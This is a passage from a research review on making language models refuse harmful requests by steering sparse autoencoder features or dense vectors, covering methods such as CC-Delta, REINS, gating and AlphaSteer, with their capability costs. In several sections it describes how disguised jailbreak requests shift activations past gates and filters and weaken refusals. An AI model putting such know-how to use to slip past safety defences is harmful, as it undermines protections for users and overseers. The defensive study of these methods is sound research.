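| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 89.4 |

The safety score measures how harmful the replies are, so unreadable text can count as safe. With no limit on the loss, CC-Delta scored at least 98.9 for safety on the main set of disguises in all four models, but fluency fell to between 0 and 20 out of 100. Even then, three of the models lost at most 5 points on MMLU, while Gemma 2 9B lost 30.8.

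Both parts of the selection method matter, at least on Llama 3.1 8B, the only model on which Assogba and colleagues tested them separately. Averaging over the whole prompt instead of the request's own words caused large drops in MMLU scores. Keeping the matched words but ranking features only by the size of their change also worsened the tradeoff. Making both changes at once destroyed fluency and MMLU scores.

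Matching the words did not help dense steering, where safety stopped improving as the strength rose. CC-Delta's final edit is also a single dense vector, so the SAE contributes by determining what goes into that vector. However, neither sparsity nor unexplained variance, two of the usual measures of SAE quality, reliably predicted the tradeoff between safety and capability across 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer.

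CC-Delta needs training examples in which the disguised prompt contains the original request verbatim, though the features it found also worked against disguises that reworded the request. A bigger weakness is that it steers the model on every prompt, harmless or not. As safety rose, the models' willingness to answer on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, fell more slowly than their scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The main drawback for ordinary users is therefore likely to be answers that follow their instructions less closely.

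### Suppressing the harmful answer as well

Raising refusal features may fail because other features still strongly promote the harmful answer. REINS, the method from Ding and colleagues, therefore suppresses those features as well. To find them, it lets the model write up to 32 tokens of its answer, which the user never sees. It then estimates how much each feature contributes to the key words in those tokens by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient (how strongly the words' probability responds to a small change in the feature).

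On Qwen3.5-4B-Base, REINS sets the 12 strongest contributors to zero throughout the reply. It raises its two refusal features for only the first eight tokens, after which the refusal should continue by itself.

Combining suppression with refusal features reduced harmful replies to GUISE's disguised requests from 90.3% to 26.3%. Suppression alone mostly turned harmful answers into harmless replies that weren't refusals, while the refusal features alone left many answers harmful.

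The next table shows the loss in capability on the same base model. It includes MT-Bench, which rates open-ended conversation out of 10, and the safe counterparts that Ding and colleagues wrote for each GUISE prompt. The last column gives results with a gate that applies REINS only to prompts that look harmful.

| | No steering | REINS | REINS with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
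| GPQA | 40.0% | 35.1% | 40.0% |
| Exam answers changed | 0% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 41.7% | 21.4% | 41.4% |
| MT-Bench | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |
| Safe counterparts refused | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |

REINS lowered scores on the two exams by about 5 points but changed more than a quarter of the answers, so many of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. On the smaller Qwen3.5-2B-Base, it changed 41.3% of the answers while both exam scores moved by less than half a point. That model's GPQA score was 26.7%, close to guessing, so it had little room to fall. Counting changed answers is a simple way to detect a large disturbance, which can occur even when the score stays steady.

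Open-ended writing suffered far more than the exams, probably because of how REINS chooses the features to suppress. It selects features that support the answer the model has begun to write, even when the prompt is harmless and the answer is useful. The exam scores don't capture this problem, because Ding and colleagues selected the features on harmful prompts and then suppressed them on a fixed set of 100 exam questions. The MT-Bench and IFEval scores probably do, if REINS selected new features for each prompt in those tests.

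All these capability results come from base models. Ding and colleagues report only safety results for the one chat model in the study, so the effect of REINS on a chat model's capability is unknown.

### Gating: steering only the risky prompts

A gate checks each prompt and turns steering on only if it looks unsafe. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with Phi-3 Mini. They used a classifier from WildGuard's makers as the gate and clamped their main refusal feature to 12 on flagged prompts.

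| | No steering | Every prompt steered | Flagged prompts steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

The gate removed most of the loss in capability and kept nearly three-quarters of the gain in refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to unsafe prompts that the classifier missed.

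The average cost of gated steering depends on how often harmless prompts open the gate. If steering lowers a score by C points when it is on, and a share f of harmless prompts trigger it, then

average loss = f × C

This assumes that steering would reduce accuracy about as much on prompts that open the gate as on the others. The table applies the formula to Phi-3 Mini's MMLU losses at clamps of 10 and 12.

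| Harmless prompts that open the gate | Average loss at clamp 10 | Average loss at clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |
| 50% | 5.1 points | 16.4 points |
| 100% | 10.2 points | 32.8 points |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, even the destructive clamp of 12 lowers scores by less than 2 points on average. But the loss is uneven, because someone who studies computer security or viruses will trigger the gate much more often than someone who asks for recipes. When O'Brien and colleagues steered every question, Phi-3 Mini's score on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 78% to 43%, and its virology score fell from 50% to 36%. For users in these fields, a gate may prevent little of the loss.

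By the same formula, the 2.6-point MMLU loss in the gated run would mean that the classifier flagged 8% of the exam questions. That seems high, and the GSM8K score didn't fall at all. The two gated scores are close to the 66.5% and 85.7% that Phi-3 Mini got when running on the SAE's reconstruction without steering. The MMLU loss may therefore come from the reconstruction rather than false alarms, although O'Brien and colleagues describe unflagged prompts as bypassing the SAE entirely.

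REINS-Gate, the gate in the last column of the REINS table, uses the SAE instead of a separate classifier. Ding and colleagues average each feature's activation over the tokens of a prompt, then compare the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. They keep the 256 features with the largest differences as a pattern of harmfulness. The gate opens for a new prompt if the prompt's averages have a high enough cosine similarity to that pattern. They set the threshold so that the gate opens for as many harmful prompts as possible, but for no more than 10% of the harmless prompts used for calibration.

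On the 4B base model, the gate opened for 99.3% of harmful test prompts, 3.5% of harmless ones overall and 4.3% of the safe counterparts. Steering every safe counterpart raised refusals by 18.7 points, so the formula predicts that gated steering would raise over-refusal by 4.3% of that, or 0.8 points. This is close to the measured increase of 1.0.

Even a gate this accurate would mostly steer harmless prompts in ordinary use, so how steering affects the responses to them still matters. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts are harmful, REINS-Gate would open for 99 of them and for about 350 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so nearly four in five steered prompts would be harmless.

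Gates are also likely to be less accurate on harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. REINS-Gate was tested on prompts from the same collection as its calibration prompts, and the classifier in the Phi-3 Mini trial came from the makers of the main test set. Because disguises make harmful requests look harmless, a gate may miss the prompts that most need steering. O'Brien and colleagues expect gated steering to inherit the classifier's weakness to such attacks.

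### Why not simply refuse flagged prompts?

Once a classifier has flagged a prompt, the engineer could return a fixed refusal instead of steering. The Phi-3 Mini results allow a rough comparison of the two. If flagged prompts respond to steering as the average prompt does, the classifier flagged about 73% of the unsafe WildGuard prompts and 5% of the safe ones. Refusing all flagged prompts and passing the rest to the unsteered model would give refusal rates of about 89% on unsafe prompts and 11% on safe ones. Gated steering achieved 85.9% and 9.1%, so at this strength steering adds very little to the classifier.

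Assogba and colleagues ran a more direct test, using OpenAI's Moderation API, a ready-made classifier, to filter the prompts. The table compares its safety scores with those of CC-Delta at a 10-point loss limit.

| Safety on the main set of disguises | No defence | CC-Delta | Prompt filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
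| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

The filter was safer on all four models. It also beat CC-Delta against PAIR at the same limit, with scores of 36.0 to 39.4. CC-Delta did better than the filter against PAIR only when the limit rose to 25 points, and then on three of the four models. CC-Delta can reach higher levels of safety than the filter, as Assogba and colleagues stress, but it loses more capability when it does.

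The comparison understates how much the filter reduces capability, because the filter's scores are those of the undefended model and leave out the harmless prompts it would block. Steering may do better on these prompts, since a gently steered model can still answer them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only the borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure. An engineer could refuse clearly harmful prompts, steer the uncertain ones at low strength and leave the rest alone. This would limit steering to prompts where its gradual effect is useful, but neither gating trial tested it.

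### A gate inside the steering vector

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for dense steering without a separate yes-or-no decision. Instead of adding the refusal direction r to every activation, it adds a vector that depends on the activation x:

x′ = x + αWPx

The matrix P keeps only the directions along which activations from harmless prompts have almost no component, so Px is close to zero for a harmless prompt. The matrix W is then fitted so that WPx is close to r for harmful prompts.

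In a two-dimensional example, suppose harmless activations lie along the first axis, so P keeps only the second coordinate. A harmless activation of (5, 0) gets no push. If W maps (0, 2) to r, a harmful activation of (4, 2) gets the full push. An unusual harmless prompt with activation (4, 1) gets half the push, whereas a conventional gate would steer it fully or not at all.

The method leaves harmless activations almost unchanged only if they resemble the ones used to build P. Activations from an unfamiliar kind of harmless prompt could lie partly in the directions that P keeps, and those from a well-disguised harmful request could lie mostly outside them. In practice, harmless activations also vary slightly in nearly every direction, so the engineer has to choose a threshold below which variation is treated as zero. A lower threshold protects harmless prompts better but leaves fewer directions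 for recognising harmful ones.

### Steering fewer tokens

Most steering methods steer at every token, which may be unnecessary. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) steers at a random fraction of tokens instead. The method combines the decoder vectors of ten SAE features into one direction of length 1 and adds it to the activation at each token with probability p.

Steering only some of the tokens was tested on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with two tasks, making the models' text less toxic and making it express fear or sadness. On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity, and steering 70% kept over 75% of the effect on each emotion. In the toxicity test on Gemma, the text became less fluent and more repetitive as the share of steered tokens grew.

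Steering half the tokens may work so well because the original steering was stronger than necessary. Eshraghi and colleagues tuned the strength for steering every token, then kept it fixed when they steered only half. If that strength had already removed nearly all the toxicity, less total steering could remove almost as much. Comparing half the tokens steered at full strength with all of them steered at half strength would settle this.

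In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' approximation, the loss grows with the square of the steering strength, which is a reason to expect the second option to do less damage. We can call the average loss from steering every token at a given strength 1 unit.

| Tokens steered | Strength | Average push | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
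| Half | 2 | 1 | 2 |

For the same average push, a few strong pushes do more harm than many weak ones. Steering only half the tokens therefore reduces harm only if the strength rises by less than about 41% (a factor of √2). Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength generally rises as the share of steered tokens falls. This estimate treats each token separately, but in a real model steering one token also affects later ones, so only an experiment can show whether steering fewer tokens more strongly does less harm overall.

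Eshraghi and colleagues didn't test refusal, knowledge or arithmetic, so their results are only suggestive for safety. Refusal may need a less random choice of tokens, since a model that begins an apology usually finishes it. REINS uses this by raising its refusal features for just eight tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues also tried deciding at random, once per text, whether to steer, and steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens, but this generally had a weaker effect. Steering each text with a probability of one half also leaves about half of them unsteered, which would be unacceptable as a defence against harmful requests.

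Their fluency results also depended on three safeguards, which they used with every steering method. One rescales the steered activation to its original length:

x″ = x′ × ‖x‖ / ‖x′‖

The other safeguards cap the feature activations and discourage repeated words during generation. Together, the safeguards sharply improved fluency and reduced repetition. Rescaling is simple enough to try with any steering method, and it prevents a strong push from producing abnormally long vectors. But it also shrinks everything else in the activation. If a push is perpendicular to x and just as long, rescaling leaves the original content at 71% of its former size. Good fluency therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has kept its knowledge.

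### Features with two signs

The SAE design can also affect how large a push the engineer needs. An ordinary Top-k SAE allows only positive activations, so it needs separate features for opposites such as male and female. *AbsTopK*, from Zhu and colleagues, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute value. If the encoder produces 3, −5, 1 and −0.5 and k is 2, an ordinary Top-k SAE keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5. One feature can then represent both ends of a scale.

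A two-signed feature for refusal might run from complying to refusing. Raising it would reduce support for complying and increase support for refusing in a single edit, much as REINS does with two sets of features. The engineer would also have fewer features to find and would be less likely to choose one half of a pair and overlook the other.

It's uncertain how much the two-signed design reduces the damage. Ordinary SAEs in the same paper already made models much safer with small MMLU losses, so the design can't be the main reason the losses there were small. Using it also requires training a new SAE, since the public suites for Gemma, Llama and Qwen use one-signed features. A two-signed feature can still have a decoder vector that disturbs the later layers, so the engineer has to test whether the new directions are less harmful.

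### A reported gain in both safety and utility

In *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts* (2025), Bhargav and Zhu steered Llama-3 8B with features chosen by contrasting unsafe prompts with ordinary instructions. They report no tradeoff between safety and utility, which improved by 18.9% and 11.1% respectively.

How to interpret this result depends on what "utility" means. Bhargav and Zhu's stated goal is a model that refuses unsafe prompts and complies with safe ones. A gain on that goal is good evidence of less over-refusal but little evidence that the answers are correct, since a steered model could agree to solve every arithmetic problem and get most of them wrong.

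Something very similar happened when O'Brien and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results for feature 22992, the second of their two Llama refusal features.

| | No steering | Feature 22992 clamped to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 59.8% | 76.5% |
| Safe prompts answered, XSTest | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 68.7% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 38.9% |

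The first two rows show steering improving both safety and utility, but the last two show that the model lost half its score on arithmetic. Bhargav and Zhu's model may not have suffered the same damage, but a measure of compliance couldn't have detected it. Their selection method may be a good one, and testing the steered model on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval would show whether it avoids the usual loss of capability.

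### Cheaper steering, or less of it?

A remedy can reduce the average loss by lowering C, the damage while steering is on, or f, the share of harmless prompts that get steered. CC-Delta has the best evidence of a lower C. Although it was active on every exam question, the four models lost only 0.6 to 2.6 points on MMLU at the 10-point limit. But it made them worse at following instructions, and its safety gains at that limit were small.

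Gates lower f and leave C unchanged. In REINS, the gate brought the MT-Bench score back up from 3.15 to 7.22 without changing the steering itself. *AlphaSteer* also works mainly by sparing harmless prompts, though it can steer a borderline prompt more weakly. Steering fewer tokens still affects every prompt, but it can reduce the damage to each one if the engineer doesn't have to raise the strength much to compensate. It is not yet known how two-signed features affect C.

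The effects of the two kinds of remedy multiply, so combining them should work well. If CC-Delta lowers the IFEval score by 9 points and a gate opens for 5% of harmless prompts, the average loss would be about 0.45 points. An engineer might then be tempted to choose a much stronger setting, because even a 40-point loss would average only 2 points. To guard against this, the engineer can collect harmless prompts that open the gate, such as questions about medicines, computer security or crime fiction, and set a separate loss limit for them.

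## Comparing the result with prompting and dense steering

Even if steering with SAE features does little damage to a model's capabilities, it is worth using only if it beats simpler methods. An engineer can write a system prompt in a few minutes, or compute a dense vector from a few hundred prompts without an SAE. Prompting performs best in the broadest comparisons. For refusal, a dense vector outperformed SAE features in the most careful comparison of the two, although that comparison may have put the SAE at a disadvantage.

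### What AxBench measured

*AxBench*, released in January 2025, compares steering methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using two layers in each model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are machine-written labels for Gemma Scope features, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling".

The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method has to tell texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. In steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it to work the concept into its answers. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

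score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives a typical example of success from a model steered towards alcohol. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The answer was rated 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, which gave it an overall score of 1.5. A perfect answer that didn't mention alcohol would have scored zero, as would a page that only repeated the word "beer".

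For each concept, *AxBench* tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and then scored the best strength on five other instructions. The prompting baseline had no strength to tune. A language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the benchmark placed that prompt before the instruction.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
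| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Difference in means applies the calculation behind the refusal direction to other concepts. It was slightly better than the SAE features at steering, winning on 59% of concepts when ties count as half.

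A mismatch between base and chat models probably doesn't explain the low SAE scores. SAE features averaged 0.16 on the 2B chat model, where *AxBench* used base-model SAEs, and 0.17 on the 9B, where it used chat-model SAEs. Poor labels may explain more. They came from an automated process that favours individual words over abstract ideas, and a feature with the wrong label scores zero even if it steers well towards a different concept.

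Another problem is that features chosen with labelled examples were far better at detecting the concept but no better at producing it (last two rows of the table).

### Features that detect and features that produce

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) respond to that gap by distinguishing input features, which activate on a pattern in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes.

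Both definitions start from a list of the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector would most promote if it fed straight into the model's final prediction step. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on tokens in this list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at the listed token that ranks highest as the next word. With r as its rank, p as its probability and V as the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they calculate

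P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it.

In Gemma 2 2B, a feature at layer 8 that activates on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores, those in late layers mostly had high output scores, and few features scored high on both.

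Arad and colleagues then reran the steering task on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only concepts whose feature had an output score of at least 0.1.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as *AxBench* reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as *AxBench* reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

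The filtered scores average about three times the published ones, the improvement Arad and colleagues emphasise, but only about one and a half times the unfiltered scores from the same rerun. At layer 31, three-quarters of the apparent gain was present before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores changed because their sample of instructions differed or the judge was unstable. Either could also have raised the scores of the other methods, which they didn't rerun.

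The filtered average also covers only the concepts that pass the filter, while the prompting average covers all 500. In a separate test on randomly chosen features, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of them. Filtering is a fair way to find features that steer well, but an engineer who needs to steer refusal can't switch to an easier concept.

*From Input to Output* (2026) compares filters at every share of concepts kept, from a few to all. On Gemma 2 2B, the paper's own filter, which uses written descriptions of what a feature responds to and what it does, scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter. If both percentages refer to the same measure, the output-score filter scored about 6% lower than no filter.

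The output score may also miss useful refusal features. It is high for features that directly promote particular words, and Arad and colleagues found few of these in early layers. O'Brien and colleagues' strongest refusal feature was at layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, so filtering by output score might well have discarded it. A refusal feature can act by changing how later layers process the request, and only a test on harmful requests would detect that.

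### Better labels, and SAEs that are easier to interpret

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the benchmark's scoring but replaced the labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, choosing a separate strength for each feature.

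On several forums, the SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. They beat the published score for difference in means, in line with the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but they still lost to prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new labels, and its score rose too, perhaps because a label like "baseball" is easier to write about than many of the old ones. LoRA and difference in means might also have improved with the new labels, but the paper compares the new SAE scores with the old scores for those two methods.

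Gemma Scope has no chat-model SAEs for layers 17 and 32, so these results come from applying base-model SAEs to a chat model, and the features were tested on the chat model itself. The results add to the evidence that SAEs trained on a base model can be reused on its chat version. However, the same procedure steered Llama 3.1 8B poorly with Llama Scope's base-model SAEs, and Jørgensen and Hansen don't explain why.

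If better labels help, SAEs with more interpretable features might steer better in general. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs for three models, covering five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. They measured steering with the *AxBench* score.

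The rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and how well it steers was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared among the densest.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token, in either direction. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when features were selected by output score. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which probably inflates the result.

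After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. But Wang and colleagues correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final score. An SAE that starts with a low score has more room to gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability stops mattering. It does suggest choosing features by testing what they do, and using their labels mainly to decide which to test first.

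### Concepts are not refusals

All these studies steer a model to bring up a subject in every answer. Refusal steering, by contrast, has to change only the answers to harmful requests. The *AxBench* score can't measure its success, because a refusal doesn't follow the instruction and would score zero.

Prompting may also have less of an advantage for refusal, because someone attempting a jailbreak is trying to override the system prompt, whereas a user who asks for help with a holiday has no reason to resist a system prompt about baseball. On Phi-3 Mini, a safety prompt barely affected the benchmark scores but stopped far fewer disguised requests than feature steering did.

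*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) compared 23 methods on 15 measures, including side effects on language quality, task performance and safety. At both model sizes tested, no activation steering method was more effective than prompting without causing more side effects overall. Anyone proposing SAE steering for refusal should therefore compare it with a well-written system prompt and test both against the same attacks.

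### Matching two methods fairly

A weak SAE edit will seem to preserve a model's abilities better than a strong dense vector, even if the SAE has nothing to do with it. Luo and colleagues set out four ways to make the comparison fairer:

- **Equal effect.** Try many strengths of each method and compare settings that produce the same amount of the target behaviour. The difference in benchmark scores is then the difference in cost.
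- **Equal size.** Compare settings that change the activations by the same proportion, ‖x′ − x‖/‖x‖, at each token. This shows which method gets more effect from a given push.
- **Same layer.** Add the dense vector only at the SAE's layer. A vector added at every layer may have the same total size but push much less at each one.
- **Same subspace.** Restrict the dense vector to directions that the chosen features can produce. If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the features' decoder vectors, the restricted version of the refusal direction r is QQᵀr.

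The subspace match is less informative as the number of features grows. In Gemma 2 9B, the restricted vector kept 68% of the refusal direction's length with 400 features and 84% with 1,600. Using 1,600 features restricts the vector very little, since the model's activations have 3,584 dimensions and 1,600 random directions would keep about √(1,600/3,584), or 67%, of the length.

Comparing methods at equal effect is most useful for choosing between them, because users notice refusals and wrong answers, not the length of a vector. Matching the methods on other quantities helps explain why one did better. In Luo and colleagues' tests of weakening refusal, whether the SAE looked better than dense steering depended heavily on whether the dense vector was applied at every layer or only at the SAE's layer.

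### Adding refusal: the dense vector kept more ability

Luo and colleagues also tested steering toward refusal, which is the change that matters for safety. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they compared adding the dense refusal direction with amplifying the refusal features whose decoder vectors were most closely aligned with it. Without steering, the model gave harmful answers to 90.8% of the test prompts and scored 70.0% on GSM8K and 69.2% on MMLU.

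| Size of push | Harmful answers, dense | Harmful answers, SAE | GSM8K, dense | GSM8K, SAE | MMLU, dense | MMLU, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 36.3% | 17.3% | 67.1% | 51.3% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| 0.30 | 29.1% | 11.7% | 67.5% | 39.8% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| 0.36 | 22.7% | 8.5% | 67.7% | 26.6% | 68.0% | 53.3% |
| 0.42 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 67.7% | 13.5% | 67.8% | 48.5% |
| 0.47 | 14.2% | 0.4% | 67.7% | 4.1% | 67.7% | 42.4% |

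At equal steering size, the SAE features prevented more harmful answers than dense steering did, but damaged arithmetic much more. That comparison doesn't clearly favor either method, because steering that prevents more harmful answers usually also does more damage to capability.

When compared at strengths that had similar effects on harmful answers, the dense vector reduced capability less than the SAE features did. The share of harmful answers was 18.1% with the dense vector at a strength of 0.42 and 17.3% with the SAE features at 0.24. The dense vector lowered the GSM8K score by 2.3 points and the MMLU score by 1.4, while the SAE features lowered them by 18.7 and 5.9 points. Each GSM8K figure is based on about 300 problems, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 16-point gap.

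Luo and colleagues make the comparison differently. They set a limit of 30% harmful answers. They measure the dense vector's capability losses at 30%, but the SAE's at 24%, well below that limit. Weaker SAE steering would have met the limit with smaller losses, so this comparison overstates the SAE's disadvantage.

The result comes from one model and three random splits of the prompts. Luo and colleagues don't specify whether the dense vector acted at one layer or all layers in this test, so the comparison may not meet their own same-layer standard. They also don't report how often the model refused safe prompts. If the dense vector made the model refuse many more of those, its advantage could shrink or disappear.

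Luo and colleagues chose features for their similarity to the refusal direction, so that both methods would have the same target. The SAE could therefore at best produce a rough copy of the dense vector, with unrelated directions mixed in. This design didn't test the main argument for SAEs, which is that they might supply a better target. The CC-Delta features that Assogba and colleagues chose did beat a dense vector applied at the same layer. The two studies used different prompts and measures, but together they suggest that an SAE is more useful for finding a new direction than for rebuilding one the engineer already has.

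### Efficacy and specificity

Comparing methods also requires a definition of damage. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* separates efficacy, whether steering changes the behaviour it targets, from specificity, whether it leaves everything else alone. It divides specificity into three parts. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity covers closely related behaviour that should stay the same. Robust specificity is whether that related behaviour still holds under unusual conditions, such as a jailbreak.

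Five dense methods were tested on four chat models. The goal was to make the models refuse fewer safe requests while still refusing harmful ones. In this test, the methods had examples of correct refusals to help preserve safety. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the difference-in-means method.

| Model | Safe requests answered | MMLU | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on the same requests with a jailbreak |
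|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8 | −7 | −4 | −28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +10 | −3 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32 | +1 | −8 | −15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +18 | 0 | +4 | −16 |

Most of these settings would have been approved on the first three columns of results alone. The loss under jailbreaks appeared in every model and with every method, though it was sometimes small. Goyal and Daumé suggest this happens because a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages an answer to the disguised one.

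They left out SAE steering, partly because earlier studies had found it weak. Their scheme can still be applied to steering that adds refusal, with the roles reversed. Efficacy is then the rise in refusals of harmful requests, and control specificity is whether the model still answers safe ones. A test of robust specificity would use safe requests in unfamiliar forms, such as a crime novelist's questions or a harmless role-play. WildGuard's safe prompts are close to this.

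### Errors that can reverse a verdict

A judge may label incoherent text as safe, which makes refusal steering look more effective than it is, or as harmful. A person checked 30 replies that Luo and colleagues' safety classifier had labeled unsafe and an automatic test had labeled incoherent, and found that all 30 were degenerate text. *Genesis Steering* (2026) avoids both errors by giving its judge four labels, including one for fluent but off-topic replies and one for gibberish. Replies with either of these two labels don't count as refusals or as harmful answers.

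Relying on one judge is risky even when the text is readable. On one set of replies from a steered Gemma 2 2B, Luo and colleagues' main classifier counted 47.7% as harmful answers, but a second classifier, which checks whether the reply carries out the request, counted 0.8%. According to *MetaSteer* (2026), steering studies typically rely on a single language model as judge, and researchers know too little about how reliable such judges are for this purpose. The judge in *AxBench* also makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave no credit for the concept "cavalry" to an answer that turned a chicken into a horse, or for "spain" to a reply that switched into Spanish.

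Counting refusals by matching stock phrases is no more reliable. On 28,400 replies to harmless requests, the judge in *Genesis Steering* found refusals in 46.3%, while a search for phrases such as "I cannot help" found them in 34.4%. The two agreed on 85.2% of replies. These figures imply that only the judge flagged a refusal in about 13% of replies and only the phrase search did in about 1.5%, so the search mostly erred by missing refusals. If one paper uses a judge and another uses phrases, a 12-point difference between their steering methods may come entirely from how they counted refusals.

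Labelling a modest number of replies by hand can show whether a model is a good enough judge. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with a person's on 250 replies and reports two disagreements, both about whether a refusal was partial or full. The paper counts a partial refusal as half a refusal, so a model that fully refuses 10 of 100 safe requests and partly refuses another 20 has a false refusal rate of 20%. Other papers might report 10% for the same replies if they ignore partial refusals, or 30% if they count them as full.

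Unequal tuning can also determine which method scores higher. A new method tested at 20 strengths has more chances to score well by luck than a dense baseline tested only at its default strength.

Finally, without an over-refusal score, a model can get a better safety score just by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. *IDEEA* (2026) shows a similar problem with truthfulness. Steering Llama 2 7B with an established dense method raised its truthfulness score, but 31% of its answers were refusals, which the truthfulness judge counted as true. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, as it would on any test that counts only harmful answers.

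### A reporting checklist

A report on refusal steering should let a reader decide whether a prompt or a dense vector would have done as well. It needs to include:

1. The exact model, the SAE and the text it was trained on, the layer, the number of features and how the researchers chose them.
2. Results at several strengths for every method, with the size of each push as a share of the activation's length.
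3. A tuned system prompt, a dense refusal vector at the SAE's layer, and random features at the same size.
4. A comparison at equal effect, such as the benchmark losses at the point where each method refuses 80% of harmful prompts.
5. Refusals of safe prompts, both plain ones and ones that resemble jailbreaks.
6. Knowledge, multi-step arithmetic and instruction following, each reported separately.
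7. At least one kind of attack that played no part in choosing the features or the strength.
8. Separate counts of refusals, harmful answers, other safe answers and incoherent text, from two judges, with a hand-labelled sample to check them.
9. The number of prompts and a margin of error for each main figure, using prompts held back from tuning.
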